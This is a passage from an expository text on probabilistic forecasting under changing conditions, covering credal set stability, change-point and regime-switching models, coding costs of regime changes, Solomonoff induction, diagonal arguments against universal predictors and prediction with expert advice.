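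Strong invariance does not guarantee narrowing either. Suppose the agent becomes certain that all the tosses use the same coin but admits every prior over biases between 0.4 and 0.6. The members of the credal set are then exchangeable, but the interval never narrows, because some members assign probability 1 to a bias of exactly 0.4 and others to a bias of 0.6.

### Stable sets that stay wide

Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, ask when repeated updating leaves a credal set unchanged. They treat an update rule as a function $f$ that turns one credal set into another and look for a *fixed point*, a set $C$ with $f(C)=C$. They prove that a fixed point exists if the space of outcomes is compact (as any finite set is) and the rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the old set makes only a small change in the new one.

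A credal set can fail to converge when the rule that updates it is not continuous. Caprio and colleagues describe a rule that moves an interval of probabilities up by a fixed step until it gets close to 1, and then back down by the same step. With a step of 0.1, the interval from 0.3 to 0.5 climbs to 0.7–0.9, then alternates forever between 0.6–0.8 and 0.7–0.9.

A fixed point can be as wide as we like. For example, if we update the set of all probability distributions over the proportion $\theta$ of ill people on a positive result from the imperfect test, we get the same set back. This is because the likelihood is never zero, so every distribution is the updated version of some distribution in the set. The set whose only member assigns probability 1 to $\theta=0.3$ is also a fixed point, and it has no width.

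The theorem also concerns one fixed rule applied repeatedly. An agent who watches a process conditions on a new observation each time, so it applies a different function at every step. Caprio and colleagues hold the evidence fixed in their main example, a method for training neural networks with several priors and likelihoods.

They also give conditions under which there is only one fixed point and repeated updating leads to it from any starting set. The starting beliefs then don't affect where the agent ends up, but the final interval need not be narrow. Suppose each update moves each end of the agent's interval halfway toward the corresponding end of the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent who starts with 0 to 1 moves to 0.2–0.8, then 0.3–0.7, and approaches 0.4–0.6. An agent who starts with a precise credence of 0.5 moves to 0.45–0.55 and approaches the same interval, becoming less precise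 at every step.

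## Change points and regime switching

In the last section, an agent who thought that every toss might use a different coin learned nothing from a million tosses. Most processes change less often than that. If somebody swaps the coin about once in a hundred tosses, recent tosses are good evidence about the next one, but the agent has to work out how many of them came from the current coin.

A *change point*, which economists call a *structural break*, is a date at which the parameters of a process change. A *regime* is a period between changes, or a recurring state, in which the parameters are constant. How much an agent can learn depends on the kind of change it faces.

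| Kind of change | Example | What the agent can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single break | Somebody swaps the coin once | The new coin's bias | The exact date of the swap |
| Repeated breaks to new parameters | Every swap brings in an unfamiliar coin | How often swaps happen and how the biases vary | The current bias, especially after a swap |
| Recurring regimes | Two coins take turns for irregular stretches | Both biases and the switching probabilities | Which coin is in use |
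| Drift | A quantity moves slightly at every step | The typical size of the moves | The current value |

A single break does little lasting harm, even to an agent that ignores it. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.8 for 1,000 tosses and 0.2 from then on. An observer with exchangeable credences gives old and new tosses the same weight. The uniform observer's forecast is about 0.5 after 1,000 tosses of the new coin, 0.26 after 9,000, and eventually close to 0.2. An agent that allows for one break at an unknown date gets close to 0.2 much sooner, because it forecasts almost entirely from the tosses after the probable break. This agent never learns the exact date, since only tosses near the break are evidence about when it happened, but the remaining uncertainty soon stops affecting its forecasts much.

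### Regimes that return

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, models an economy whose average growth rate occasionally shifts between a few values according to a Markov chain. The economist observes growth but not the state of the chain. When Hamilton fitted the model to US real GNP after the Second World War, the two states were positive and negative growth. He suggests that shifts between them could serve as an objective definition of a recession. His estimates imply that a typical recession permanently lowers the level of GNP by 3%.

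The model comes with a *filter*, a procedure that updates the probability of each regime with each new growth figure. The example here uses round numbers instead of Hamilton's estimates and leaves out the effect of past growth on present growth, which his model includes. Quarterly growth is normally distributed in each regime, with a mean of 1% in an expansion and −0.5% in a recession, and a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points in both. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.9, and a recession with probability 0.75.

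If the probability of being in a recession this quarter is $p$, the probability for next quarter, before the new figure arrives, is

$$0.75\,p+0.1\,(1-p)=0.1+0.65\,p .$$

The agent then applies Bayes' rule to the new growth figure. Growth of −0.5% is 7.4 times as probable in a recession as in an expansion, and growth of 1% is 7.4 times as probable in an expansion as in a recession. The table starts from a 5% probability of recession.

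| Growth this quarter | Probability of recession before the figure | Probability after the figure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 13% | 53% |
| −0.5% | 44% | 86% |
| 1% | 66% | 21% |
| 1% | 23% | 4% |

This agent knows every parameter of the process, so a longer record could not improve its forecasts. It is still undecided after one bad quarter, and its probability that the next quarter will be a recession always stays between 10% and 75%. Its starting belief also matters less over time. If two agents disagree about the present regime, their disagreement about the next quarter's regime is only 0.65 times as large, even before the new figure arrives.

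If the switching probabilities are fixed and the first regime has its long-run probability (here 2/7 for a recession), the growth rates are stationary, though the level of GNP is not. An agent that doesn't know the parameters can therefore learn them. Al-Najjar and Shmaya use such an economy to illustrate their theorem. A hidden state, good or bad, persists from one period to the next with some probability above 1/2, and the agent sees a signal that is correct with another probability above 1/2. The signals are not a Markov chain of any order, so a good forecast depends on the whole record. The agent's beliefs about the two probabilities still converge to the truth, and its forecasts weakly merge with those of someone who knows both probabilities but doesn't see the hidden state. Someone who did see the state would continue to forecast better than either of them.

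### The time since the last change

If regimes never return, the agent can't match the present one to an earlier one. It has to estimate how long the present regime has lasted and forecast from the data since it began. Adams and MacKay (2007) give an exact method for this in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. They assume that the data within a regime are independent draws from one distribution, and that every change replaces its parameters with a fresh draw from a known prior.

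The *run length* $r_t$ is the number of observations since the last change, and the *hazard rate* $h$ is the probability per step that a change occurs. The hazard rate may depend on the run length, but we keep it constant here. Let $\pi_t(r)$ be the probability that an agent using only the last $r$ observations would have given to the newest one. At every step, each possible run either grows by one,

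$$P(r_t=r+1,\;x_1,\dots,x_t)=(1-h)\,\pi_t(r)\,P(r_{t-1}=r,\;x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

or ends, in which case the run length returns to zero:

$$P(r_t=0,\;x_1,\dots,x_t)=h\sum_r \pi_t(r)\,P(r_{t-1}=r,\;x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Dividing by the total gives the probability of each run length. The forecast for the next observation is the average of the forecasts from every possible run length, weighted by these probabilities. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection (2021)* points out that this is essentially the standard recursion for hidden Markov models. The hidden state here is the age of the regime, whereas in Hamilton's filter it is the regime's identity.

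Suppose 100 tosses of a coin have produced 80 heads and 20 tails, and then five tails arrive in a row. The hazard rate is 0.01 and every coin has a uniform prior. If nothing has changed, the five tails have probability

$$\frac{21}{102}\times\frac{22}{103}\times\frac{23}{104}\times\frac{24}{105}\times\frac{25}{106}\approx 0.00052 .$$

If a new coin came in just before the five tails, their probability is 1/6, 318 times as large as with no change. The prior odds of a change at that point are 1 to 99, so the agent now favours a change by about 3.2 to 1. After the first of the five tails, the odds were about 41 to 1 against a change. If five more tails followed, the odds would be about 1,600 to 1 in favour.

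The coin could also have changed partway through the five tails. If we include these possibilities but ignore changes before the hundredth toss, the odds of a recent change are about 4.3 to 1 and the agent forecasts heads with probability 0.27. The observer with exchangeable credences and a uniform prior still forecasts 81/107, or 0.76.

These figures depend on the hazard rate. With a rate of 0.001, the same five tails would leave the odds at about 3 to 1 against a change just before them. An agent who expects frequent changes reacts faster but raises more false alarms. Five tosses are too few to show which rate is right.

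Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements taken while drilling a well, the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero at the visible jumps. The predictive variance rose immediately after each jump because the agent had stopped relying on the earlier data.

The exact method must track every possible run length, so the computation at each step grows with the length of the record. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding long runs whose total probability is below a threshold such as one in 10,000. The average computation per step then depends on how long regimes usually last.

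*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning (2025)* restates the recursion, under the name "runlength with prior reset", for models that predict an output from an input. When a run ends, the model returns to its prior and starts learning again. This version dates changes slightly differently. Adams and MacKay use the old run to forecast the observation at which the run length becomes zero, whereas the 2025 version uses the new run.

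### Where sharpening stops

If the hazard rate and the distribution of new biases are constant, the coin-swapping process is stationary and ergodic. An agent who knows both already knows the process's ergodic component, so the theorem about weak merging does not guarantee any further improvement. Yet the agent has to learn each coin's bias from scratch. With a hazard rate of 0.01, a coin lasts 100 tosses on average, and even if the agent knew exactly when it arrived, the posterior standard deviation of a bias near 1/2 would have fallen only to about 0.05 by then.

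Drift sets a similar limit without any abrupt changes. Suppose a quantity moves at every step by a normally distributed amount with variance 0.01, and we observe it with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Let $v_n$ be the variance of the agent's posterior for the current value after $n$ observations. The next move adds 0.01 to it, and the next observation then reduces it:

$$v_{n+1}=\frac{v_n+0.01}{v_n+0.01+1}.$$

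The table shows the result for an agent who begins with no information about the quantity.

| Observations | Posterior variance without drift | Posterior variance with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

With drift, the variance settles at about 0.095, as if only the last ten observations or so counted. The newest observation gets a weight of 0.095 in the estimate, and each earlier one gets 0.905 times the weight of the one after it. The settled variance is roughly the square root of the product of the drift variance and the noise variance, so if the drift variance were 100 times smaller, the agent would in effect use only ten times as many observations.

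The agent's disagreement with others, however, keeps shrinking. Consider two agents whose priors have the same large variance but different means. Each observation multiplies the difference between their estimates by at most 0.905, so after 100 observations less than one part in 20,000 of it remains. A credal set containing both priors, and those with means in between, narrows faster than it would without drift, because drift makes everyone forget their priors. But the members' posteriors stop concentrating, and their forecasts never merge with those of someone who can see the current value.

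How much this matters depends on the noise. Here the agent's forecast of the next observation has a variance of 1.105. Knowing the current value would reduce that only to 1.01, so most of the uncertainty would remain. The difference would matter much more to an agent that had to act on the hidden quantity itself, as a navigator does with a ship's position.

For coins, an agent can imitate this kind of forgetting by discounting old tosses. If it uses Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with $s=2$ and multiplies all its past counts by 0.98 at every toss, the discounted counts approach a total of 50. The interval for the next toss then approaches a width of 2/52, or about 0.04, and never gets narrower than that. With a factor of 0.998, the total would approach 500 and the width would approach about 0.004.

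A longer memory gives a narrower interval but responds more slowly to changes, and the delay does not show in the width. If the coin's chance of heads has been 0.8 for a long time, the interval for the agent with the shorter memory is typically around 0.77 to 0.81. If the chance then drops to 0.2, the interval stays 0.04 wide, but on average it is still about 0.66 to 0.70 after ten tosses and about 0.27 to 0.31 after 100.

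If an agent uses run lengths with Walley's priors, its intervals widen when a change seems likely. They also have a minimum width, because however long the present regime has lasted, the next toss may come from a new coin, about which the agent has vacuous beliefs. If the probability of a new coin is 0.01, the interval is always at least 0.01 wide.

### The cost of a change

As with the compression methods discussed earlier, we can use extra bits of code to measure how much a forecaster loses by not knowing the process. Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, found the smallest possible loss for a source with finitely many abrupt changes at unknown dates. For a record of length $n$, it is about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for each unknown parameter in each regime, plus $\log_2 n$ bits for each change.

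Both terms can be read as numbers of bits. Specifying one of $n$ dates takes $\log_2 n$ bits. A record of $n$ tosses determines a bias only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so there are roughly $\sqrt n$ distinguishable values, and specifying one takes half as many bits as specifying a date.

Each swap to an unfamiliar coin thus adds about $1.5\log_2 n$ bits to the code length, or 15 bits in a record of 1,000 tosses and 30 bits in a record of a million. Merhav proved that, for almost all combinations of parameters and change dates, no code can do better, and that a forecaster can achieve this bound without knowing the record's length in advance.

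Ten changes in a million tosses add about 310 bits of loss, or 0.0003 bits per toss, including the loss from learning the first coin. If the coin changes at tosses 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the first million tosses include about 20 changes, which add about 600 bits, and the average added loss still tends to zero. This is true whenever the number of changes in $n$ tosses grows more slowly than $n/\log n$.

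When changes keep coming at a steady rate, the loss depends on the average length of a regime, $m$. Shamir and Costello (2004), in *Universal lossless coding for sources with repeating statistics*, give the minimum loss as $\tfrac12\log_2 m$ bits for every parameter in every regime, plus $\log_2 m$ bits for the date of each change. If each coin lasts 100 tosses on average, this is about 10 bits per coin, or 0.1 bits per toss, the same loss as forecasting heads with probability 0.68 for a fair coin. The loss continues for as long as the coins keep changing. With an average of 10,000 tosses per coin, it is 0.002 bits per toss. The average loss per toss therefore vanishes only if changes become rare.

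A change to a familiar regime usually takes fewer bits than a change to a new one, because the agent doesn't have to learn the parameters again. Shamir and Costello show that returning to one of $s$ known states takes about $\log_2 s$ bits beyond those needed for the date, while the bits needed to learn the states in the first place become negligible in a long record. Suppose somebody rolls a die and replaces it every 100 rolls on average. A new die has five unknown probabilities, so each change to an unfamiliar die takes about 23 bits. If only two dice alternate, a change takes about 8 bits. The advantage disappears if there are so many states that picking out the right one takes as many bits as learning its parameters from scratch.

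Even an agent who knows both dice exactly loses bits by not knowing when they will change. *Hierarchical Partitioning Forecaster (2023)* breaks this loss down for a forecaster that switches between experts, each of which could be one of the dice. With a switching probability of 0.01, each switch adds $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, and each step without a switch adds 0.014 bits. If switches occur at that rate, the loss averages about 0.08 bits per roll. The forecaster can also lower its switching probability over time, using $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. It then doesn't need to know the true rate, and the steps without a switch add at most $\log_2 n$ bits in total over $n$ rolls, but late switches add more loss than early ones.

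None of this requires the changes to be random. György, Linder and Lugosi (2011), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, compare a forecaster with the best strategy, chosen in hindsight, that switches experts at most $C$ times. For losses such as code length, the worst-case extra loss is at least of order $(C+1)\log n$, and several algorithms achieve this order on every sequence. No forecaster can keep up with a strategy that may switch at every step. György and colleagues also show how to greatly reduce computation by considering fewer starting dates for the current regime, which increases the extra loss by only a constant factor.

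### Learning across regimes

So far the agent has known the distribution of new biases. If it doesn't know that distribution, each regime is evidence about the next one. If the agent judges the regimes exchangeable and their supply is unlimited, de Finetti's theorem applies to whole regimes instead of tosses, with an unknown distribution of regimes in place of the unknown bias.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, built a forecasting method on this idea. They assume that each regime's parameters are drawn from a common distribution, which they call the *meta distribution*, and their agent updates its beliefs about this distribution by Bayes' rule as new regimes occur. The more alike the regimes turn out to be, the more precisely the agent can predict the parameters of the next one. Its forecast for a future month averages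 over the number of breaks that could occur by then, including none, weighted by their probabilities. With a 1% chance of a break each month, for example, the present regime has a 55% chance of lasting another five years. In the other 45% of cases at least one break occurs, and the agent uses the meta distribution to predict the new regime's parameters.

Hamilton's model is the special case in which the meta distribution has only a few possible values. Pesaran and colleagues note in the 2004 working-paper version that assuming states recur makes estimation more efficient when they do, but leads to inconsistent estimates when they don't.

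The working paper applies the method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. The data up to December 1997 supported six breaks since 1947. Forecasts for each of the next 60 months had a root mean squared error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for ordinary estimates from the full sample, 2.00 for estimates from the latest five years, and 2.04 for a method that discounted old data by 5% a month. Allowing for new breaks therefore reduced the error by about a third, far more than discarding or discounting old data did.

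This evidence is limited, however, because all 60 forecasts were made from a single starting date, and the authors found signs of a new break around the end of 2000, which favoured a model that expected breaks. After 2000, interest rates fell sharply, and forecasts that assumed no further breaks were much too high.

Learning about the meta distribution is slow because each regime counts as roughly one observation. Six breaks give only seven regimes. If coins' biases vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, seven coins determine the average bias to within about 0.04, even when the agent knows each bias exactly. Determining it to within 0.01 would take 100 coins. With so few regimes, the prior matters too. When Pesaran and colleagues used a prior that allowed too little variation between regimes, the estimates for all seven clustered around the common average, although their results were insensitive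 to most of their prior assumptions.

Learning about the meta distribution helps the agent only with regimes similar to those it has already seen. Suppose many past coins had biases near 0.7, and the agent now expects a new coin's bias to follow a beta distribution with parameters 56 and 24, which has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.05. If the new coin is like the earlier ones, the agent forecasts well from the first toss. If the new coin has a bias of 0.1, the agent learns about it more slowly than someone with no experience and a uniform prior, even though the agent knows that the coin has changed. After 2 heads in 20 tosses, the agent's forecast is 58/100, or 0.58, whereas a uniform prior would have given 3/22, or 0.14. After 10 heads in 100 tosses, the agent's forecast is still 0.37.

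The agent can protect itself by holding back some credence from the pattern it has learned. If it gives 5% to the possibility that a new coin's bias is uniformly distributed, the same 20 tosses favour that possibility by about 3,300 to 1, and the forecast falls to 0.14 almost immediately. While the coins remain familiar, the reserve adds less than a tenth of a bit per regime to the agent's log loss. But it helps only with new biases. If the next regime were an alternating sequence of heads and tails, the agent would keep forecasting about 1/2 until the regime ended, because both components of its prior assume tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

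Order can matter for regimes too, as it did for the footballer's penalties. If regimes are becoming shorter, or each one is more volatile than the last, the average of past regimes is a poor guide to the next. An agent with exchangeable credences about regimes cannot discover such a trend, however many regimes it sees.

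## Universal prediction without symmetry assumptions

An agent could discover that regimes are getting shorter if it had given some prior weight to a process in which they shorten. The same is true of any other pattern that a symmetry rules out. So an agent could write down a very long list of candidate processes, give each a positive weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule, instead of judging whether order or the starting date matters.

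A *mixture predictor* works this way. The list may be infinite, but it must be *countable*, which means that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. If $\nu_i(x)$ is the probability that the $i$th process gives to a string $x$, and $w_i$ is its prior weight, the mixture gives the string the probability

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

A Bayesian mixture forecasts the next outcome by averaging its candidates' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The same mixture can include coins, Markov chains, processes with change points and single fixed sequences as candidates.

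### A bound on the total error

Suppose that one of the candidates, $\mu$, produces the data, and that its prior weight is $w$. No term in the sum is negative, so $\xi(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$ for every string, and therefore

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\ln\frac1w .$$

Averaged over the strings that $\mu$ produces, the left-hand side equals the sum, over all steps so far, of the expected relative entropy between the true forecast and the mixture's. At each step, the relative entropy is at least as large as the squared error, which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, define as the squared difference between the two forecasts, added up over the possible outcomes. It follows that

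$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\Big[\sum_a\big(\mu(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})-\xi(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]\le\ln\frac1w .$$

The bound covers the infinite future. If specifying the process takes 100 bits and its weight is $2^{-100}$, the total expected squared error is at most $100\ln 2$, or about 69.3. Each step with a squared error above 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so we should expect fewer than 7,000 such steps. For coin tosses, a squared error of 0.01 means that the forecast probability of heads is off by about 0.07.

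Because the total expected squared error is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability one, and the mixture merges with the true process $\mu$. It merges strongly, by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, because any event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under the mixture. The argument does not require $\mu$ to be exchangeable or stationary. For example, two coins with biases 0.8 and 0.2 could be tossed in alternating runs, each two tosses longer than the one before. A forecaster who gives this process a weight of 1/1,000 has a total expected squared error of at most 6.9.

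The guarantee is stronger than the weak merging that stationary beliefs provide, but it applies to fewer processes, because a countable list has to leave out most of the uncountably many stationary ergodic processes.

The bound also limits only the total error, not when it occurs. A process that behaves like a fair coin for a billion tosses and then produces only heads is easy to describe, but a forecaster can't detect the change until it happens. The total can also be very large if the process is complicated. For the endlessly repeating string of a million coin tosses from the discussion of stationarity, writing the string into a program takes about a million bits, so the bound is about 693,000. A forecaster who can do no better than assign heads a probability of 1/2 until the string repeats accumulates a squared error of 500,000 before then.

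### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed putting every computable process on the list. A process is *computable* if some program can calculate the probability of any finite string to any precision. There are only countably many programs, so the computable processes are countable too. They include every coin with a computable bias, and the war economy with any computable rule for its peaceful years.

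Solomonoff gives a process $\nu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest program on a fixed *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. This length is called the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $\nu$. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The mixture's total expected squared error is then at most about $0.69\,K(\mu)$.

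Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978, and Marcus Hutter and others later extended it. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* covers arbitrary classes and weights and any finite number of outcomes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares the expected number of errors for Solomonoff's predictor and for one that knows the true distribution.

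The guarantee is easiest to see for a sequence that a program computes exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of program from a general theorem, but counting directly gives a limit of one per bit. If the predictor guesses the more probable outcome and is wrong, the actual outcome had a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the whole string falls by at least half. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, that probability never falls below $2^{-100}$, so the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the predictor gives a wrong outcome at step $t$ a probability below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

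For random processes, the theorems guarantee convergence only with probability one. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, studies convergence on individual sequences. If the candidates are coins whose biases leave a gap, as with the agent who excluded every bias between 0.6 and 0.8, convergence can fail even on some sequences that are random by a generalised definition.

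All these results assume *realizability*, which means that the true process is on the list and has positive weight. With Solomonoff's list, the process must therefore be computable, though the sequence it produces need not be. A fair coin, for example, is a computable process that almost never produces a computable sequence. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers it hard to evaluate the claim that nature generates data only by computable processes.

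A predictor can still learn when realizability fails. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are uncomputable, so most coin biases are missing from Solomonoff's list. But there are computable biases arbitrarily close to every bias, and Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that Solomonoff's predictor still learns to forecast every coin. However, its total error may no longer be finite, and strong merging fails for most biases, as it did for the uniform observer.

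### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that no method can eventually detect every computable pattern and also have computable forecasts. He was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, which he thought should do both.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's forecasts never converge to the outcomes, and it loses at least one bit per step. The sequence is still computable, because one can generate it by running the predictor and choosing outcomes this way.

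The construction can produce strict alternation against Laplace's rule, as in Belot's snow example. Adding that sequence to the predictor's list would let it learn the pattern, since an observer who gives alternation 1% credence learns it within a few tosses. But the amended predictor is also computable, so the construction produces another sequence that it predicts badly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that systematically adding many such rivals makes the computation much longer, and the predictor's loss can still grow without limit. The rival that beats it needs only about as much computation as the predictor itself.

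Putnam's argument does not rule out computable predictors for narrower classes, such as coins or Markov chains. It also leaves open an incomputable predictor that can be approximated, which Leonid Levin's rigorous version of Solomonoff's theory tries to provide. No program can list all the computable processes and nothing else, because it would have to determine which programs keep producing outcomes forever. Levin's list therefore includes programs that may stop, so the probabilities of the possible next outcomes can add up to less than 1. A program can still approximate the mixture's probability for any string by producing rising estimates that converge to it.

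A forecast, however, is the ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can move in either direction. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that forecasts can't be approximated from below. Suppose they could be. We show the predictor 1s until the approximation to its probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, then show it a 0, and repeat this forever. The sequence is computable, but before every 0 the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, which contradicts the convergence theorem. So we can compute estimates that converge to the right forecast, but we can't in general tell how close the latest estimate is.

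In practice, a forecaster has to stop the computation at some point and use the result. This makes the predictor computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that no computable approximation has the long-run behaviour that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive.

Li and Teng show that a small approximation error can greatly increase prediction error for processes with low prior weight. They consider a predictor whose total expected log loss exceeds the exact mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits when the data come from the mixture itself. If the data instead come from a process with prior weight $w$, the approximation can add about $\eta/w$ to the squared error. With $\eta = 0.001$, this is about 1 for a weight of 1/1,000 and about $10^{27}$ for a weight of $2^{-100}$. For the smaller weight, the exact mixture's squared error is at most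 69.3.

Errors this large are possible because the mixture assigns some strings very low probability. If a string has probability $q$ under the mixture, an approximation can replace the next $\eta/q$ forecasts after that string with 1/2 and still stay within its allowed error. If a process is certain to produce the string, the approximation will make all of these bad forecasts. The added error, averaged over processes by prior weight, is only of order $\eta$, so the approximation can do terribly on rare processes even though it does well on typical ones.

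### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If one universal machine can run another's programs using a 50-bit translator, the shortest program for any process is at most 50 bits longer on the first machine than on the second. The bound on total error then grows by at most 34.7. This maximum increase is the same for every process and becomes unimportant as data accumulate.

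The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal early on. For any string already observed, we can design one universal machine on which a very short program prints that string followed by heads forever, and another on which an equally short program continues with tails. Two people who adopt these machines will make opposite forecasts from the same data. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Such sequences have probability zero under every computable process, so someone who assumes realizability will not expect to see one.

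Solomonoff's supporters often present his theory as a justification of Occam's razor, because it gives simpler processes more weight. Sterkenburg objects that simplicity contributes nothing to the convergence proof, which works for any positive weights. The weights do determine the bound for each process, but they sum to at most 1, so any choice gives very little weight to all but finitely many processes. The theorem does not determine which processes should get more.

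### When a class has any predictor at all

An agent may know enough to restrict attention to some class of processes. Mixtures are still the right kind of predictor when the class is uncountable and the agent can't list all its members. Daniil Ryabko (2009) proved in *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* that if some predictor succeeds on every process in a class, then so does a mixture of countably many processes from that class.

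He proved this for two standards of success, strong merging and the weaker requirement that the expected relative entropy per step tend to zero. Under the weaker standard, Laplace's rule predicts every coin, whatever its bias, and so does a mixture of the coins with rational biases, of which there are countably many. No predictor meets the stronger standard for every coin, because it would have to give positive probability to each possible long-run frequency of heads, and there are uncountably many.

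For strong merging, the proof selects the members of the mixture one at a time. Suppose a predictor $\rho$ succeeds on every process in the class. For each process, consider the set of infinite sequences on which the likelihood ratio of the process to $\rho$ tends to a positive, finite limit. The process gives this set probability 1, and $\rho$ gives it positive probability.

We first choose a process whose set has nearly the largest probability under $\rho$, then one whose set adds nearly as much new probability as possible, and so on. The added probabilities must shrink to zero because their sum is at most 1. If some process in the class gave positive probability to sequences outside all the chosen sets, so would $\rho$. But then the added probabilities could not have shrunk to zero, because that process would have been available at every stage. The chosen sets together therefore have probability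 1 under every process in the class, and any mixture that gives positive weight to all the chosen processes merges strongly with every process in the class.

The theorem does not specify which processes to choose when nobody knows a successful predictor. In the longer paper *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009), Ryabko gives conditions that sometimes lead to a construction. His 2020 book strengthens the result. For any class and any predictor, there is a mixture of the class's members such that, whichever member produces the data, the mixture's expected log loss after $n$ steps exceeds the predictor's by at most about $8\log_2 n$ bits, plus smaller terms. For a million steps, $8\log_2 n$ is about 160 bits.

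### Processes that some stationary predictor handles

People who forecast stock prices or written text with a stationary model hope that some stationary model predicts the source well enough, though they seldom believe the source is stationary. Ryabko calls this the "middle case" because it lies between assuming realizability and assuming nothing. A single predictor can learn every stationary process on average, so one might expect a single predictor to learn every process that some stationary model predicts well.

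Ryabko and Ryabko proved in 2015 that none can. Their proof uses the stationary process from the discussion of learning rates, which can imitate any given sequence and gives that sequence's first $n$ outcomes a probability of at least about $0.6/n^2$. Its total loss in forecasting the sequence is therefore at most about $2\log_2 n+0.7$ bits. For 1,000 outcomes this bound is 20.7 bits, or 0.02 bits per outcome, and the average loss tends to zero as $n$ grows.

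Every infinite sequence therefore has a stationary predictor that handles it, so the class includes all sequences. But no single predictor can succeed on all of them. Given any predictor, we can again build a sequence by choosing at each step an outcome to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step. Unlike Putnam's argument, this one also applies to incomputable predictors, because the sequence no longer has to be computable.

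Ryabko and Ryabko show that a single predictor can predict well every process that some hidden Markov chain with finitely many states predicts well. They also show that no predictor can do this if the chain may have countably infinitely many states, as the imitating process does.

### Prediction with expert advice

Another response is to assume nothing about the data and accept a weaker guarantee. In *prediction with expert advice*, a forecaster sees the forecasts of a pool of experts before each outcome and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. A mixture $\xi$ that gives expert $\nu_i$ weight $w_i$ satisfies $\xi(x)\ge w_i\nu_i(x)$ for every string $x$, so its log loss exceeds that expert's by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits. With 1,000 experts of equal weight, the extra loss is at most 10 bits on any sequence of any length. Ryabko remarks that people find it confusing at first that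 this constant does not depend on the process that generates the data.

Suppose the pool consists of two observers from earlier sections, one with a uniform prior over coins and the other with a uniform prior over Markov chains. On the 20 alternating tosses, the first loses 21.9 bits and the second 7.8. An equal mixture of the two loses 8.8 bits, one bit more than the better observer.

On the sequence 00110011…, however, both experts forecast close to 1/2 in the long run, and so does the mixture. The bound on its extra loss relative to the best expert still holds, but it loses about one bit per toss on a perfectly regular sequence. If realizability holds, this bound also limits how far the mixture's forecasts are from the true probabilities. Without realizability, the forecaster knows only that no expert in the pool did much better.

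Much of the research on expert advice concerns single guesses instead of probabilities, and the pool of experts is usually finite or countable. With an uncountable pool, mixtures can fail. Ryabko constructs a class for which some predictor keeps up, on average, with the best member whatever the data, but no Bayesian mixture does. He concludes that it is better to enlarge the class until it contains the true process, even if no predictor can then bring the average error to zero.

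### Families of universal priors

Someone who can't choose between universal machines might adopt a credal set of universal priors, each giving positive weight to every computable process. If the true process is computable, every member's forecasts converge to the truth. Whether the range of forecasts across the set also narrows depends on how much the members' weights can differ.

Suppose that the members' odds between any two processes never differ by more than a factor of $C$. Bayes' rule multiplies every member's odds by the same likelihood ratio, so this remains true after any data. As data accumulate, a single member's posterior concentrates on processes whose forecasts are nearly correct. If $C$ is 1,000 and one member's odds on those processes are a million to one, every other member's odds on them are at least a thousand to one. All the members' forecasts are then nearly correct,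 so the interval they span shrinks toward zero.

Requiring every member to give the true process substantial weight isn't enough. Suppose a fair coin produces the data, and every member gives the fair coin weight 0.1. For every finite string, one member puts nearly all of its remaining 0.9 on that string followed by heads forever, and another does the same with tails. Both spread the tiny remainder over all other computable processes.

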